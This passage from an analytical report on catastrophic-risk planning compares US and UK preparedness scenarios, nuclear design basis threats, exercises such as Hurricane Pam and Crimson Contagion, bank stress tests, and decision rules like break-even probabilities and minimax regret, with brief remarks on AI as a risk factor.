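Davis's method makes this judgement easier. The planner doesn't have to estimate the annual probability of any event, and would choose the mobile teams whether they put the biological share at 20%, 40% or 60%. The method helps less when every affordable option fails in at least one scenario, because the planner then has to decide which failure to accept.

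### Local scenarios after 2011

In March 2011, President Obama replaced the 2003 directive. The new National Preparedness Goal listed 31 core capabilities (32 from 2015), ranging from preventing an attack to rebuilding afterwards. The federal government also carried out a national risk assessment that estimated the frequency and consequences of major events.

States, cities and tribes now choose their own scenarios, which have replaced the national list of fifteen. In guidance from 2018, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) asks communities to identify the threats and hazards that concern them most, describe how each would affect them, and set a target for each capability. Communities then compare the targets with what they can do now. FEMA supplies standard wording for the targets, and communities fill in the numbers. For example, the region above might enter 800 patients and one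 day.

Under this system, a coastal city can plan for a hurricane and a farming state for an animal disease, while the common wording lets FEMA compare their answers. FEMA tells communities to consider both how likely an event is and how severely it would test them, so they now consider likelihood explicitly from the start. Letting communities choose their own scenarios works less well for deliberate attacks, because a small city may reasonably decide that terrorists are unlikely to target it. If every small city decides the same, none of them will be ready if one is attacked.

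In March 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order that gives states and local governments a larger role in preparedness. It also calls for a national risk register that would quantify natural and deliberate risks and help set federal budget priorities. The register would bring the United States closer to a method Britain already uses.

### The UK's reasonable worst-case scenario

Britain scores each of its scenarios for likelihood as well as impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of an internal security assessment and covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst case, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". Internal guidance released by the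 UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains that this approach stops officials from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

The impact score runs from 1 to 5 and reflects the most severe consequences across seven areas, such as human welfare, essential services and the economy. The likelihood score also has five levels.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the assessment period |
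|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The wide bands make it easier for experts to agree on a score. The £1bn attack on the insurer's portfolio would score 2 whether its annual probability was 0.2% or 0.4%. But a small disagreement near a boundary can still change the score, and an estimate of 0.6% would raise it to 3.

The assessment period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious risks, because attackers' plans and abilities change faster. This makes the scores harder to compare. If a flood and an attack each have a 1.5% chance of happening in any year, the flood has about a 7% chance over five years and would score 4, while the attack has about a 3% chance over two years and would score 3.

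Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments estimate the likelihood of floods and accidents from data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, officials consider the attackers' intent and capability and the targets' vulnerability, and use the intelligence agencies' standard scale for expressing probability. The published chart shows both sets of scores in the same way, although those for attacks usually rest on much weaker evidence.

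Like an exceedance probability, a likelihood score has to cover all events at least as bad as the scenario. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill with an unknown disease, whereas planners had concentrated on influenza before COVID-19. The guide gives a pandemic on that scale a 5% to 25% chance over five years.

The guide treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a single emergency. Officials must show how chronic risks could make each sudden event worse. The guide predicts that AI will speed up cyberattacks and let less skilled people carry them out. If these changes raised an attack's two-year probability from 0.8% to 4%, its likelihood score would rise by only one point.

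### The attacker a nuclear site must defeat

Nuclear regulators specify the attacker rather than the disaster. A design basis threat describes the number, skills and equipment of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, and whether an employee is helping them. The United States has had such rules since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*.

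Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains how a government should write a design basis threat, the specification of the attackers a nuclear site must defend against. Officials begin with intelligence about real groups and keep those that could cause an unacceptable release of radiation and might want to do so. They must not dismiss a group because a site's current defences would stop it, since the site could remove those defences if the specification no longer required them. Nor should they combine the worst features of every group, because the specification has to describe an attacker who could plausibly exist.

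Officials then adjust the assumed attacker for policy reasons. They might make it stronger to allow for gaps in the intelligence, or weaker because the extra protection would cost too much. The final specification is therefore partly a decision about how much security to pay for. Governments keep the details secret because an attacker who read them would know what force the site could not handle.

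Each site works out how such an attacker might proceed and designs its defences to match. Suppose the attackers need ten minutes to get from the outer fence to the reactor's safety equipment, and guards can reach them six minutes after an alarm. A fence sensor that detects 90% of intruders gives the guards a 90% chance of arriving in time. A second sensor two minutes further in, where the attackers still need eight minutes, raises the chance to 98% if it detects 80% of those the first one misses. An alarm on the last door would not help, because the attackers would need only four more minutes from there.

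The site can measure these conditional probabilities by running drills. The guards must also win the fight once they arrive, and the site can test this with mock attacks.

The regulator can change how safe a site has to be without changing the specified attacker. In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed keeping the design basis threat but dropping the minimum of ten armed responders at each site. Some sites could rely entirely on the police or other outside forces, with the Commission's advance approval. The main aim would be to keep radiation doses from any release below set limits, rather than to prevent serious damage to the reactor core. The Commission estimates that the changes would save the industry between $557m and $1.01bn over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

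The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the rule would tolerate attacks with larger radioactive releases than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its nuclear safety director, Edwin Lyman, said local police might arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists. The Commission replied that existing reactors would meet the new aim by continuing to prevent core damage, and that sites would still have to stop the same attacker.

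Both can be right, because the effect depends on which sites adopt the new options and how strictly the Commission reviews them. In the example, police who needed 20 minutes would always arrive too late unless the site built barriers that delayed the attackers longer than that. The proposal was probably still pending in October 2026, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the same presidential order.

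### Attackers stronger than the specification

An American region that has built its target capability can still use it in an attack larger than the one it planned for. If the biological attack caused twice as many casualties, the hospitals would still treat 800 people a day, and the region would ask its neighbours and the federal government for help with the rest. Most emergency services fail gradually like this, so a target based on too small an attack has some value.

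Britain excludes the most extreme attacks from its scenarios but prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of essential services. Its stockpiles and response teams could therefore help after an attack that no scenario described. But its risk register does not specify what responders must achieve, so a reader cannot tell how far an attack could exceed the reasonable worst case before overwhelming them.

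A nuclear site can fail much more abruptly. If better-equipped attackers got from the fence to the safety equipment in five minutes instead of ten, the guards would arrive a minute too late even if every sensor worked.

Under the IAEA's approach, the site must defeat attackers up to a certain strength, and the government has the main responsibility for anyone stronger, although the site may have to help. American law has drawn a similar line since 1967. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, a reactor's owner does not have to design it to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The Commission's later update of the design basis threat covered attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*.

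This division defines where a private company's duty ends, which neither of the other systems does. But it can be hard to apply, since a terrorist group with a foreign government's support might fall on either side. The division also protects the public only if the government can do its part. Soldiers stationed an hour away could not stop a five-minute attack, so the government would have to detect the plot beforehand, keep forces close to the site or prepare to deal with the release of radiation.

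## Exercises and stress tests compared with the disasters that followed

A few disasters have struck soon after an exercise or stress test on something similar, so what planners prepared for can be compared with what happened. The best-known cases are natural disasters and financial failures, not attacks. They are still relevant to attacks, because an organisation that ignores the findings of a hurricane exercise may also ignore those of a terrorism exercise. The senator who opened the 2006 hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-403* argued similarly that if the country could not manage a hurricane it had predicted and could track, it had to question its readiness for a "stealthier, more sinister terrorist attack".

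### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, about 300 officials spent eight days in Baton Rouge planning for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. Madhu Beriwal's company, IEM, ran the exercise for FEMA. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006) describes the scenario as a slow category 3 hurricane that leaves 10 to 20 feet of water in New Orleans. Officials used it to write new plans for rescue, shelter and medical care. Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, also as a category 3 storm.

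| | Forecast for Pam | Katrina, as of January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | about 60,000 |
| Buildings lost | about 234,000 | about 250,000 homes |
| Debris in Louisiana | 12.5m tons | 22m tons |
| Share of people who left before landfall | 36% | 80% to 90% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | about 61,000 | about 1,100, with over 3,000 missing |

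The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) later put the total for all states at more than 1,500 deaths.

The larger evacuation explains only part of the gap in deaths. The forecast implied that about 5% of the 1.2 million people who stayed would die. At that rate, Katrina would have killed roughly 10,000 to 19,000 people in Louisiana, more than twice the actual toll even counting everyone missing as dead. Either the forecast overestimated the danger to those who stayed, or rescuers did much better than expected.

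The Pam scenario also left out levee breaks. Its water flowed over the levees, but in Katrina the levees broke. Water can keep pouring through a broken levee after the storm surge has fallen too low to flow over an intact one. According to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Senator Susan Collins said the states had planned to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees. After FEMA cut the funding, they simulated a less severe storm and dropped the evacuation.

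Officials held a second workshop in late 2004 but postponed the next until July 2005. The last workshop ended five days before Katrina. Officials never reached several topics, including security, communications, and command and control, and nobody had trained with the unfinished plan. *Hurricane Katrina* finds that Pam had put federal, state and local officials on notice, and that Louisiana should have given more thought to filling the gaps in federal funding.

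More money would have helped, but the work would probably still have been unfinished when Katrina struck, 13 months after the first workshop. Beriwal estimates that writing an emergency plan, training people to use it and testing it normally takes two and a half to four and a half years.

### Crimson Contagion and Covid-19

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran its Crimson Contagion exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019, months before the Covid-19 pandemic began. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists catch a new strain of influenza in China and carry it home. The exercise began at the point in the scenario 47 days after doctors identified the first American case, in Chicago. Forecasts in the scenario projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. Covid-19 also spread from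 China with travellers, and it killed more than a million Americans.

The exercise exposed several problems that hampered the real response. HHS was supposed to lead the government's effort, but it could not assign tasks to other departments and lacked the money to pay for their help. It would need more than $10bn immediately to secure vaccines and other supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and other countries would compete for the same imports. States closed schools at different times, which confused participants.

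HuffPost relayed a New York Times report that the Trump administration then did little about many of these lessons. But HHS completed its report only in January 2020, the month the virus reached the United States. GAO's *Biodefense After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) reports that, according to HHS and FEMA officials, the pandemic began before they could act on the findings. Even if the government had accepted every finding in August, it could not have built a domestic mask industry by January.

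Lack of time is a weaker excuse for failing to fix problems that agencies already knew about. GAO examined 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks from 2009 to 2019 and found 155 weaknesses that involved more than one federal department. Two-thirds concerned coordinating the response or sharing information, and such weaknesses appeared throughout the decade. Agencies did not routinely compare their results to look for common causes.

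Some of the earlier warnings came from exercises about terrorism. A 2010 exercise on an anthrax attack found that state and local authorities needed to know more about what information each federal agency required. A 2015 exercise found that the government lacked the extra capacity to respond to a biological attack. Agencies could therefore have learned some of what they needed for Covid-19 from a scenario about a deliberate attack with a different disease.

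### Britain's influenza and MERS exercises

Britain rehearsed for both influenza and a coronavirus in 2016. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* describes Exercise Cygnus as a three-day simulation of an H2N2 influenza pandemic. Peters, in *Lloyd*, reports that the exercise's final report found the country's preparedness "not currently sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Exercise Alice concerned MERS, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus related to the one that causes Covid-19.

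In *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) explains why the two exercises did not prepare Britain for Covid-19. Planners expected influenza to infect much of the population but a dangerous new disease to cause few cases, so nobody prepared for a new disease on the scale of an influenza pandemic. Public Health England regarded a few hundred cases of such a disease as "large scale", and its testing and contact-tracing systems could handle only small outbreaks.

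The Covid Inquiry found that Britain had prepared for the "wrong" pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. More than 235,000 people had died from causes involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023.

The poor preparation had other causes besides the concentration on influenza. Hallett found that exercises between 2003 and 2016 had repeatedly revealed problems with testing, contact tracing, isolation, border controls and spare capacity in hospitals and social care. Exercises and real outbreaks involving MERS and Ebola had shown the need for a mass quarantine system. The Department of Health began to study how East Asian countries handled mass quarantine, then paused the work to free staff for other priorities.

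By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus had still not been fully implemented. Officials blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, which had taken staff from pandemic planning. Hallett accepts that this caused delay but concludes that the work would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. Peters reports evidence that the government also kept the findings from local authorities. This made it harder to act on one of the main lessons, the shortage of social care capacity, because local authorities arrange much of that care.

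Planners had also not fully assessed the risks of restrictions such as lockdowns. Britain's economic output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. Hallett wants a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering the first outbreak through to later waves, so that planners also examine the effects of their response.

Hallett concludes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if governments had held such exercises and acted on earlier findings. The repeated warnings about testing and isolation make this plausible. But exercises alone would not have been enough, since governments had already failed to act on many of these warnings.

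### Financial tests that missed the decisive risk

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee American mortgages. From 2002, their regulator used a stress test to calculate how much capital they needed to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and large changes in interest rates. Both companies were still passing the test months before the government took control of them in September 2008.

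Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) identified two main faults. The regulator did not update the model's estimates as the mortgage market changed, and the fall in house prices it assumed was too mild. Such errors multiply, so a model that predicts half the true number of defaults and half the true loss on each one predicts only a quarter of the total loss.

The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the European Banking Authority's stress test in July 2011. The test projected that its core capital ratio would be 10.4% in a severe recession, about twice the 5% pass mark. Less than three months later, Dexia needed a government rescue. It had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, which lenders became unwilling to renew. The test measured banks' capital but did not assess whether they had enough cash to repay their lenders.

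Silicon Valley Bank never took the Federal Reserve's stress test. It grew large enough to qualify in 2021, but under the Fed's transition rules its first test would have been in 2024. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it intended to hold until they matured were worth about $15bn less than their value in its accounts, nearly as much as its equity of about $16bn. Depositors withdrew $42bn on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

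The Fed's 2023 stress test would probably not have revealed SVB's weakness even if SVB had taken it, because interest rates fell in the main scenario, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. A scenario with rising rates might not have revealed it either. Capital rules let SVB ignore market losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, so its capital ratio could have looked healthy while depositors were losing confidence. The Fed would have needed to combine rising rates with withdrawals large enough to force SVB to sell those bonds.

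The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the collapse found, however, that Silicon Valley Bank had failed its own tests of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis. The bank had also changed its modelling assumptions in a way that made its interest-rate risk look smaller.

### Preparation that helped

The unfinished plan for Hurricane Pam did help after Katrina. Officials at the workshops had chosen three universities as places to treat people leaving the flooded area. Responders set up medical sites at two of them, Louisiana State and Nicholls State. Almost 100,000 people passed through two of the medical sites used after the storm.

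Participants had also devised a "lily-pad" rescue method, in which crews take people to the nearest safe high ground and return for others while a second group moves the first people onward. Rescuers used it during the floods, when the Coast Guard and Louisiana's wildlife agency together saved more than 36,000 people.

Beriwal has an interest in showing that the exercise worked, but state and local officials also told the Senate that responders had used ideas from it, according to Government Executive. Beriwal reported that one federal official guessed responders had used almost 75% of the plan. The use of the universities is stronger evidence, because officials had named those sites before the storm. Even so, responders might have found suitable buildings without the plan, so it is hard to say how many lives it saved.

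Preparing for one emergency can help in another. Two former British ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that Operation Yellowhammer had left the government better able to respond to the pandemic. The government had recruited about 15,000 staff whom it could move to pandemic work. Other evidence to the Inquiry showed that it had also increased its stocks of critical medicines and learned more about essential supply chains. The ministers had reason to defend their record, but the extra staff and medicines would have been useful in either emergency. The operation also delayed pandemic planning, so its overall effect is unclear.

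South Korea learned from a real outbreak, MERS in 2015, which it fought with border controls and other measures. By 2020 it could contain far more cases of a dangerous new disease than Britain could. Christopher Wormald, the most senior official in Britain's health department, told the Inquiry that this capacity was the key difference between the two countries' responses. The comparison supports building such capacity in advance, although the countries differed in many other ways.

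### Why famous matches can mislead

Crimson Contagion looks less remarkable alongside the other exercises that American agencies ran. GAO counted 74 federal interagency exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019, and knew the scenario for 71 of them.

| Scenario | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Deliberate release affecting people | 24 |
| Natural influenza | 22 |
| Other natural human disease | 13 |
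| Animal or plant disease | 12 |

Thirty-five of the exercises concerned natural human diseases. If each had an independent 5% chance of resembling the next pandemic closely enough for journalists to notice, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did. A close match is therefore weak evidence that planners had foreseen the pandemic, though the weaknesses they found may still have been real.

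The 24 exercises on deliberate releases get much less attention because no comparable attack followed them. They may still have been useful. An attack could yet happen, or better defences may have discouraged one. The exercises may also have improved the response to natural outbreaks.

Inquiries create a second bias, because governments usually investigate disasters that were handled badly. Suppose 100 towns each find a serious weakness in a flood exercise, and 60 of them fix it. Floods then hit a tenth of each group. The six flooded towns that fixed the weakness cope well and attract little attention, while the four that didn't suffer badly and hold public inquiries. Someone who read only the inquiries would find that every town in them had ignored its exercise, although most of the 100 had acted.

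This bias affects Pam and Cygnus too. They show that governments can ignore an exercise's findings, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to track a large sample of exercises, including those that no disaster followed.

### Do exercises improve the response?

GAO's review covers 74 exercises but does not measure whether they improved later performance. GAO did not assess how well agencies had designed the exercises, and it found detailed information on only 42. For some of the others, agencies had written no report or could not find one. American agencies also have no standard way to review exercises or record the findings, which makes the results hard to combine.

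Officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that preparedness had improved steadily since the 2009 influenza pandemic, partly because of exercises. But some of the federal and state officials GAO interviewed felt underprepared for Covid-19. Both accounts could be right, since preparedness can improve and still be inadequate for a much larger emergency.

The twelve states that joined Crimson Contagion could be compared with other states to judge whether the exercise helped, but better-prepared states may be more willing to take part. Suppose the twelve later took five days to open emergency treatment centres, while the others took seven. If the twelve had already been two days faster in an emergency before the exercise, the exercise might have made no difference.

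Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing at random which states hold an exercise first, then giving every state the same surprise drill before the remaining states hold theirs. They could measure how long each state takes to open its treatment centres and how many weaknesses it has fixed. A drill cannot reproduce everything about a real attack, but it would let researchers learn whether the exercise had helped without waiting for an attack.

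## Which decisions need a probability

An exercise or stress test can reveal a weakness without showing whether it is worth the cost of fixing. Planners can often decide that even when they disagree about how likely a disaster is, because they only need to know whether its probability is high enough to justify the cost.

If a protective measure costs *C* a year and would reduce the loss from an attack by Δ*L*, and the attack has an annual probability of *p*, the measure saves *p* × Δ*L* a year on average. It is worth buying when:

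*p* > *C* ÷ Δ*L*

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. For a measure that costs $20m a year and would avoid a $10bn loss, it is 0.2%. If credible estimates of the attack's probability run from 0.5% to 5%, experts who disagree by a factor of ten should all still favour the measure. If the estimates run from 0.01% to 5%, the disagreement affects the choice. Estimates of severe AI risks can differ this much.

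Δ*L* includes only the loss the measure would avoid. If it would prevent a fifth of the $10bn loss, the break-even probability rises to 1%. Planners should also compare the measure with cheaper alternatives. If a basic version costs $5m a year and avoids $6bn, it pays for itself above a probability of about 0.08%. The full version costs $15m a year more and avoids another $4bn, so the extra spending is worthwhile only above 0.375%.

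The rule assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average result. A company that might not survive a $10bn loss could reasonably pay more for protection. If the company is worth $12bn and considers each halving of its wealth equally bad, its break-even probability for the full version, compared with no protection, falls from 0.2% to about 0.09%.

### Break-even tests of security rules

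American agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, but the benefit of preventing attacks is hard to estimate. In November 2024, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used a break-even analysis to support proposed cybersecurity rules for railways and pipelines. The freight rail requirements would cost about $98m a year, so they would break even if they prevented one $10bn incident every 102 years, or one $1bn incident every ten years. An industry association estimated that a nationwide freight rail shutdown would cost more than $2bn a day, so a $10bn incident would equal such a shutdown lasting almost five days.

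TSA concluded that the benefits were likely to justify the costs. That may be right, but the break-even figures alone don't show it, because they don't include how often such incidents would happen without the rules or what share the rules would prevent. If the rules prevented half of them, a $10bn incident would have to be expected about once every 51 years without the rules for them to break even.

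The choice of incident can also make the same rule look easy or hard to justify. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) examined a plan to require passports or similar documents at American land borders, which would cost about $360m a year. They used Risk Management Solutions' terrorism model to estimate average terrorism losses of $2.7bn to $5.2bn a year. To cover its cost, the rule had to reduce all terrorism losses by 7% to 13%.

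They then compared the rule's cost, this time taken as $425m a year, with the losses from a nuclear attack. To break even, the rule would need to prevent one detonation every hundred years at the model's average nuclear loss of $42bn, or one every 1,400 years at the largest loss, $625bn. Either side of a debate over the rule could quote a figure from this work, with supporters choosing the 1,400 years and opponents the 13%.

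LaTourrette and Willis think a single scenario best suits a measure aimed at one kind of weapon or target. Border checks affect many kinds of attack, and terrorists might switch to one that the checks do not prevent, so LaTourrette and Willis prefer to measure the reduction in total risk. But estimating total risk requires attack probabilities, which a break-even analysis can otherwise leave out. When they halved or doubled the estimated risk and changed the value placed on deaths and injuries, the risk reduction needed to break even ranged from 3.5% to 35%.

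### What different decisions require

Some decisions need a fairly precise probability, while others need only a bound or no probability at all.

| Decision | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| Setting an insurance premium | An estimate or a narrow range |
| Dividing a budget between two hazards | How likely one is relative to the other |
| Checking a limit on acceptable risk | An upper bound |
| Weighing benefits against a rare harm | Whether it is above or below break-even |
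| Checking whether a recovery plan works | None |
| Finding a supplier that many services share | None |
| Sizing response capacity for a mandated event | None |
| Measuring recovery time | None |

Pricing needs the most precise probability estimate. If experts' estimates of the annual chance of a £1bn attack range from 0.2% to 1%, the expected cost of covering it is between £2m and £10m a year. An insurer can confidently accept a premium above £10m and refuse one below £2m, but for anything in between it has to decide which experts to believe.

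A city dividing a fixed budget needs to know how much more likely one catastrophe is than another, but not the probability of each. If it can spend the same money on avoiding a $10bn loss from a blackout or a $40bn loss from an epidemic, it should choose the blackout measure only if a blackout is more than four times as likely. To confirm that a risk is within an acceptable limit, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious release of radiation each year, a regulator needs to know only that the highest credible estimate is below the limit.

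A team can carry out the last four tasks in the table by investigating its own organisation. If a drill shows that the emergency number for a software supplier no longer works, the company can correct it without discussing the odds of an attack. For more expensive repairs, the company still has to decide whether they are worth the money.

### Releasing a product and requiring capital

Deciding whether to release a product can require both tests and probabilities. If a new AI model would bring benefits worth $50m a year, but criminals might use it in an attack that would cost $10bn, releasing it is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the annual chance of the attack. Only the added risk counts because the criminals might be able to use another model instead.

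If a safeguard blocked 90% of these attacks, the company could accept ten times as much added risk before safeguards, or 5 percentage points. Testers could estimate the share blocked by trying to get past the safeguard, although real attackers might be more skilled or persistent.

The decision becomes easier if the testers find a serious fault that takes a week to repair. A week's delay costs about $1m in lost benefits, so the repair is worthwhile if it reduces the total chance of an attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. People who disagree about whether the model should ever be released could still agree to fix the fault first.

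Capital requirements are another borderline case. We could calculate without a probability that the insurer in the first example was £200m short of its pass mark. Assume that holding another £200m would cost it £10m a year, and that without the money the £1bn attack would drive away its customers and ruin it. If its owners would then lose £1bn, their break-even probability is 1%, so an estimate of 0.4% gives them no reason to raise the capital. If policyholders and others would lose a further £4bn, the combined break-even probability is 0.2%, and the supervisor has good reason to require the extra capital.

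The supervisor therefore needs to know only that the probability is above 0.2%. Calculating the amount of capital from the probability requires a more precise estimate. In the earlier example, raising the estimate from 0.2% to 1% more than doubled the requirement.

### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a method called robust decision making for problems where experts cannot agree on the probabilities. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) argues that trying to predict the future can be counterproductive in such cases. Analysts using the method simulate a proposed plan in many possible futures, identify the conditions under which it succeeds or fails, then revise the plan and test it again.

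For example, a water company might want to repair all its damaged sites within seven days of a cyberattack. Its crews can repair four sites a day once spare parts arrive. The attack could damage from 1 to 40 sites, and the parts could take up to ten days. In whole days and sites, there are 440 combinations, and the company misses its deadline in 75% of them.

Knowing which combinations fail is more useful than knowing the percentage. The company can repair up to 12 sites in time if the parts take four days, but if they take seven, it will miss the deadline however small the attack is. Keeping the parts in its own warehouse would cut the failures to 30% of the combinations, while doubling the number of crews would cut them only to 55%. The extra crews would do better than the warehouse only if the attack damaged more than 28 sites and the parts arrived within about three days.

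The company can now ask its suppliers how long deliveries would take in an emergency, a much easier question than how likely an attack is. It still has to judge whether an attack is likely enough to justify the cost of the warehouse.

*Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007) compared three policies, including the existing federal insurance programme and no programme. The completed study, RAND's *The Federal Role in Terrorism Insurance*, concluded that the programme had several benefits for conventional attacks, but specific reforms could improve the results for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. Politicians could consider those reforms without first agreeing on how likely each type of attack was.

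The percentage of futures in which a plan fails is not its probability of failure, although the two are easy to confuse. If the water company's analysts also included attacks on 41 to 80 sites, the warehouse plan would fail in 65% of the combinations instead of 30%, but the real risk would be the same. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) chose not to weight the 28 AI crisis scenarios in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* by likelihood, but they acknowledge that the selection of scenarios then acts as a hidden set of weights.

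Mengesha and colleagues ran a pilot that used five rules to rank the capabilities governments would need in a crisis. Most of the rules produced similar rankings, with coordination between institutions near the top. If that result held up, governments could start work on coordination before agreeing on a rule. But a rule that counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis ranked the ability to contain deployed AI systems first. The evidence is thin, because the researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, and none more than twice. They present the rankings as an illustration.

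### Minimax regret

If planners have only a range of probabilities and it includes the break-even point, they also need a rule for choosing an option. One such rule is minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been.

The table applies it to the basic and full protection described earlier, using experts' estimates of the attack's probability, which range from 0.01% to 0.5%. The expected cost is the annual spending on protection plus the average loss that remains.

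| Protection | Expected cost at 0.01% | Expected cost at 0.5% | Regret at 0.01% | Regret at 0.5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1m | $50m | None | $30m | $30m |
| Basic | $5.4m | $25m | $4.4m | $5m | $5m |
| Full | $20m | $20m | $19m | None | $19m |

Basic protection has the smallest maximum regret. It is not the cheapest option at either probability, but it is at most $5m worse than the cheapest.

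The result depends heavily on the most extreme estimates. The rule recommends full protection if the top of the range exceeds about 0.85%, even if only one expert's estimate is that high. Applying the rule directly to whether the attack happens, without any probabilities, makes this sensitivity to extremes much worse. A planner who buys nothing and is attacked regrets losing almost $10bn, while one who buys full protection and is never attacked regrets wasting $20m. The rule would therefore recommend full protection even if the attack had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening.

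Other rules give different answers. A planner who minimizes cost at the worst probability in the range would buy full protection, while one who assumes the best probability would buy none. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) uses a numerical example to show how such rules differ. Planners should agree on a rule beforehand, because choosing one after seeing the results lets them justify almost any decision.

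### The Bayesian objection

Bayesian decision theorists argue that planners cannot avoid probabilities by declining to state them. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had given every event a single probability. A risk-neutral planner who would pay $20m a year to avoid the $10bn loss, but would not pay $30m, acts as if the attack has an annual probability between 0.2% and 0.3%.

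Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) reply in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that choosing a single probability without relevant information is arbitrary, and that it can be more rational to admit this than to pretend to know. The planner can instead use a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the history and problems of this approach.

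A set of probabilities can be enough to settle a choice. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls it "objectively rational" to choose one option over another if its expected result is at least as good under every probability in the set. If the set runs from 0.5% to 5%, buying the $20m measure is objectively rational. If it runs from 0.01% to 5%, neither buying nor refusing is. The planner could then choose the option with the better worst expected result, which the paper calls "subjectively rational". Here that means buying the measure.

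In this choice the planner is acting as if the probability were 5%, as a Bayesian could point out, but the same planner may act on a different probability in another choice. For example, an insurer that puts the chance of a £1bn attack at between 0.2% and 1% might refuse to sell cover for less than £10m, but also refuse to pay more than £2m for the same cover. No single probability explains both prices if the insurer is risk-neutral.

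This caution can lead someone to miss a guaranteed profit. Someone who thinks an event has a probability between 20% and 80% might turn down a bet that wins £12 if it happens and loses £8 if it does not. They might then also turn down the opposite bet, which loses £8 if the event happens and wins £12 if it does not, although accepting both would earn £4 either way. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar example to argue that rational people need single probabilities. Chandler replies that Elga did not justify the strict principle behind his argument, and that at least one way of using sets of probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker version. A planner who knows that both bets will be offered can consider them together.

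The Bayesian objection is strongest when the choice depends on where in the range the probability lies. Planners who act in that case should say which estimates would justify their decision, because they are implicitly relying on some of them.

### Using scenarios and probabilities together

An electricity company could use both methods to decide whether to build a backup control centre for $20m a year. It first prescribes an attack and finds that the centre would reduce the loss from $10bn to $4bn. Its security team then tries to break into the existing control system and succeeds in 30% of attempts. The centre would save an average of $1.8bn per attempted attack, so it is worth building if the annual chance of an attempt is above about 1.1%.

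The company can wait until this point to ask experts about the attackers, and it need only ask how likely an attempt is each year. If their estimates run from 2% to 10%, the control centre would save between $36m and $180m a year. A flood barrier at the same price might save $2bn in a flood that has a 1.5% chance of happening each year, or $30m a year on average. The control centre would save more even at the lowest estimate, so the company should build it first.

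It should also repeat the break-in tests on a design that includes the backup centre, because attackers might try to disable both. If they disabled both in half of the successful attacks, the centre would save only $18m to $90m a year. At the low end, that would be less than the centre costs, so the flood barrier might be the better choice.

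## What AI evaluations and risk models can estimate

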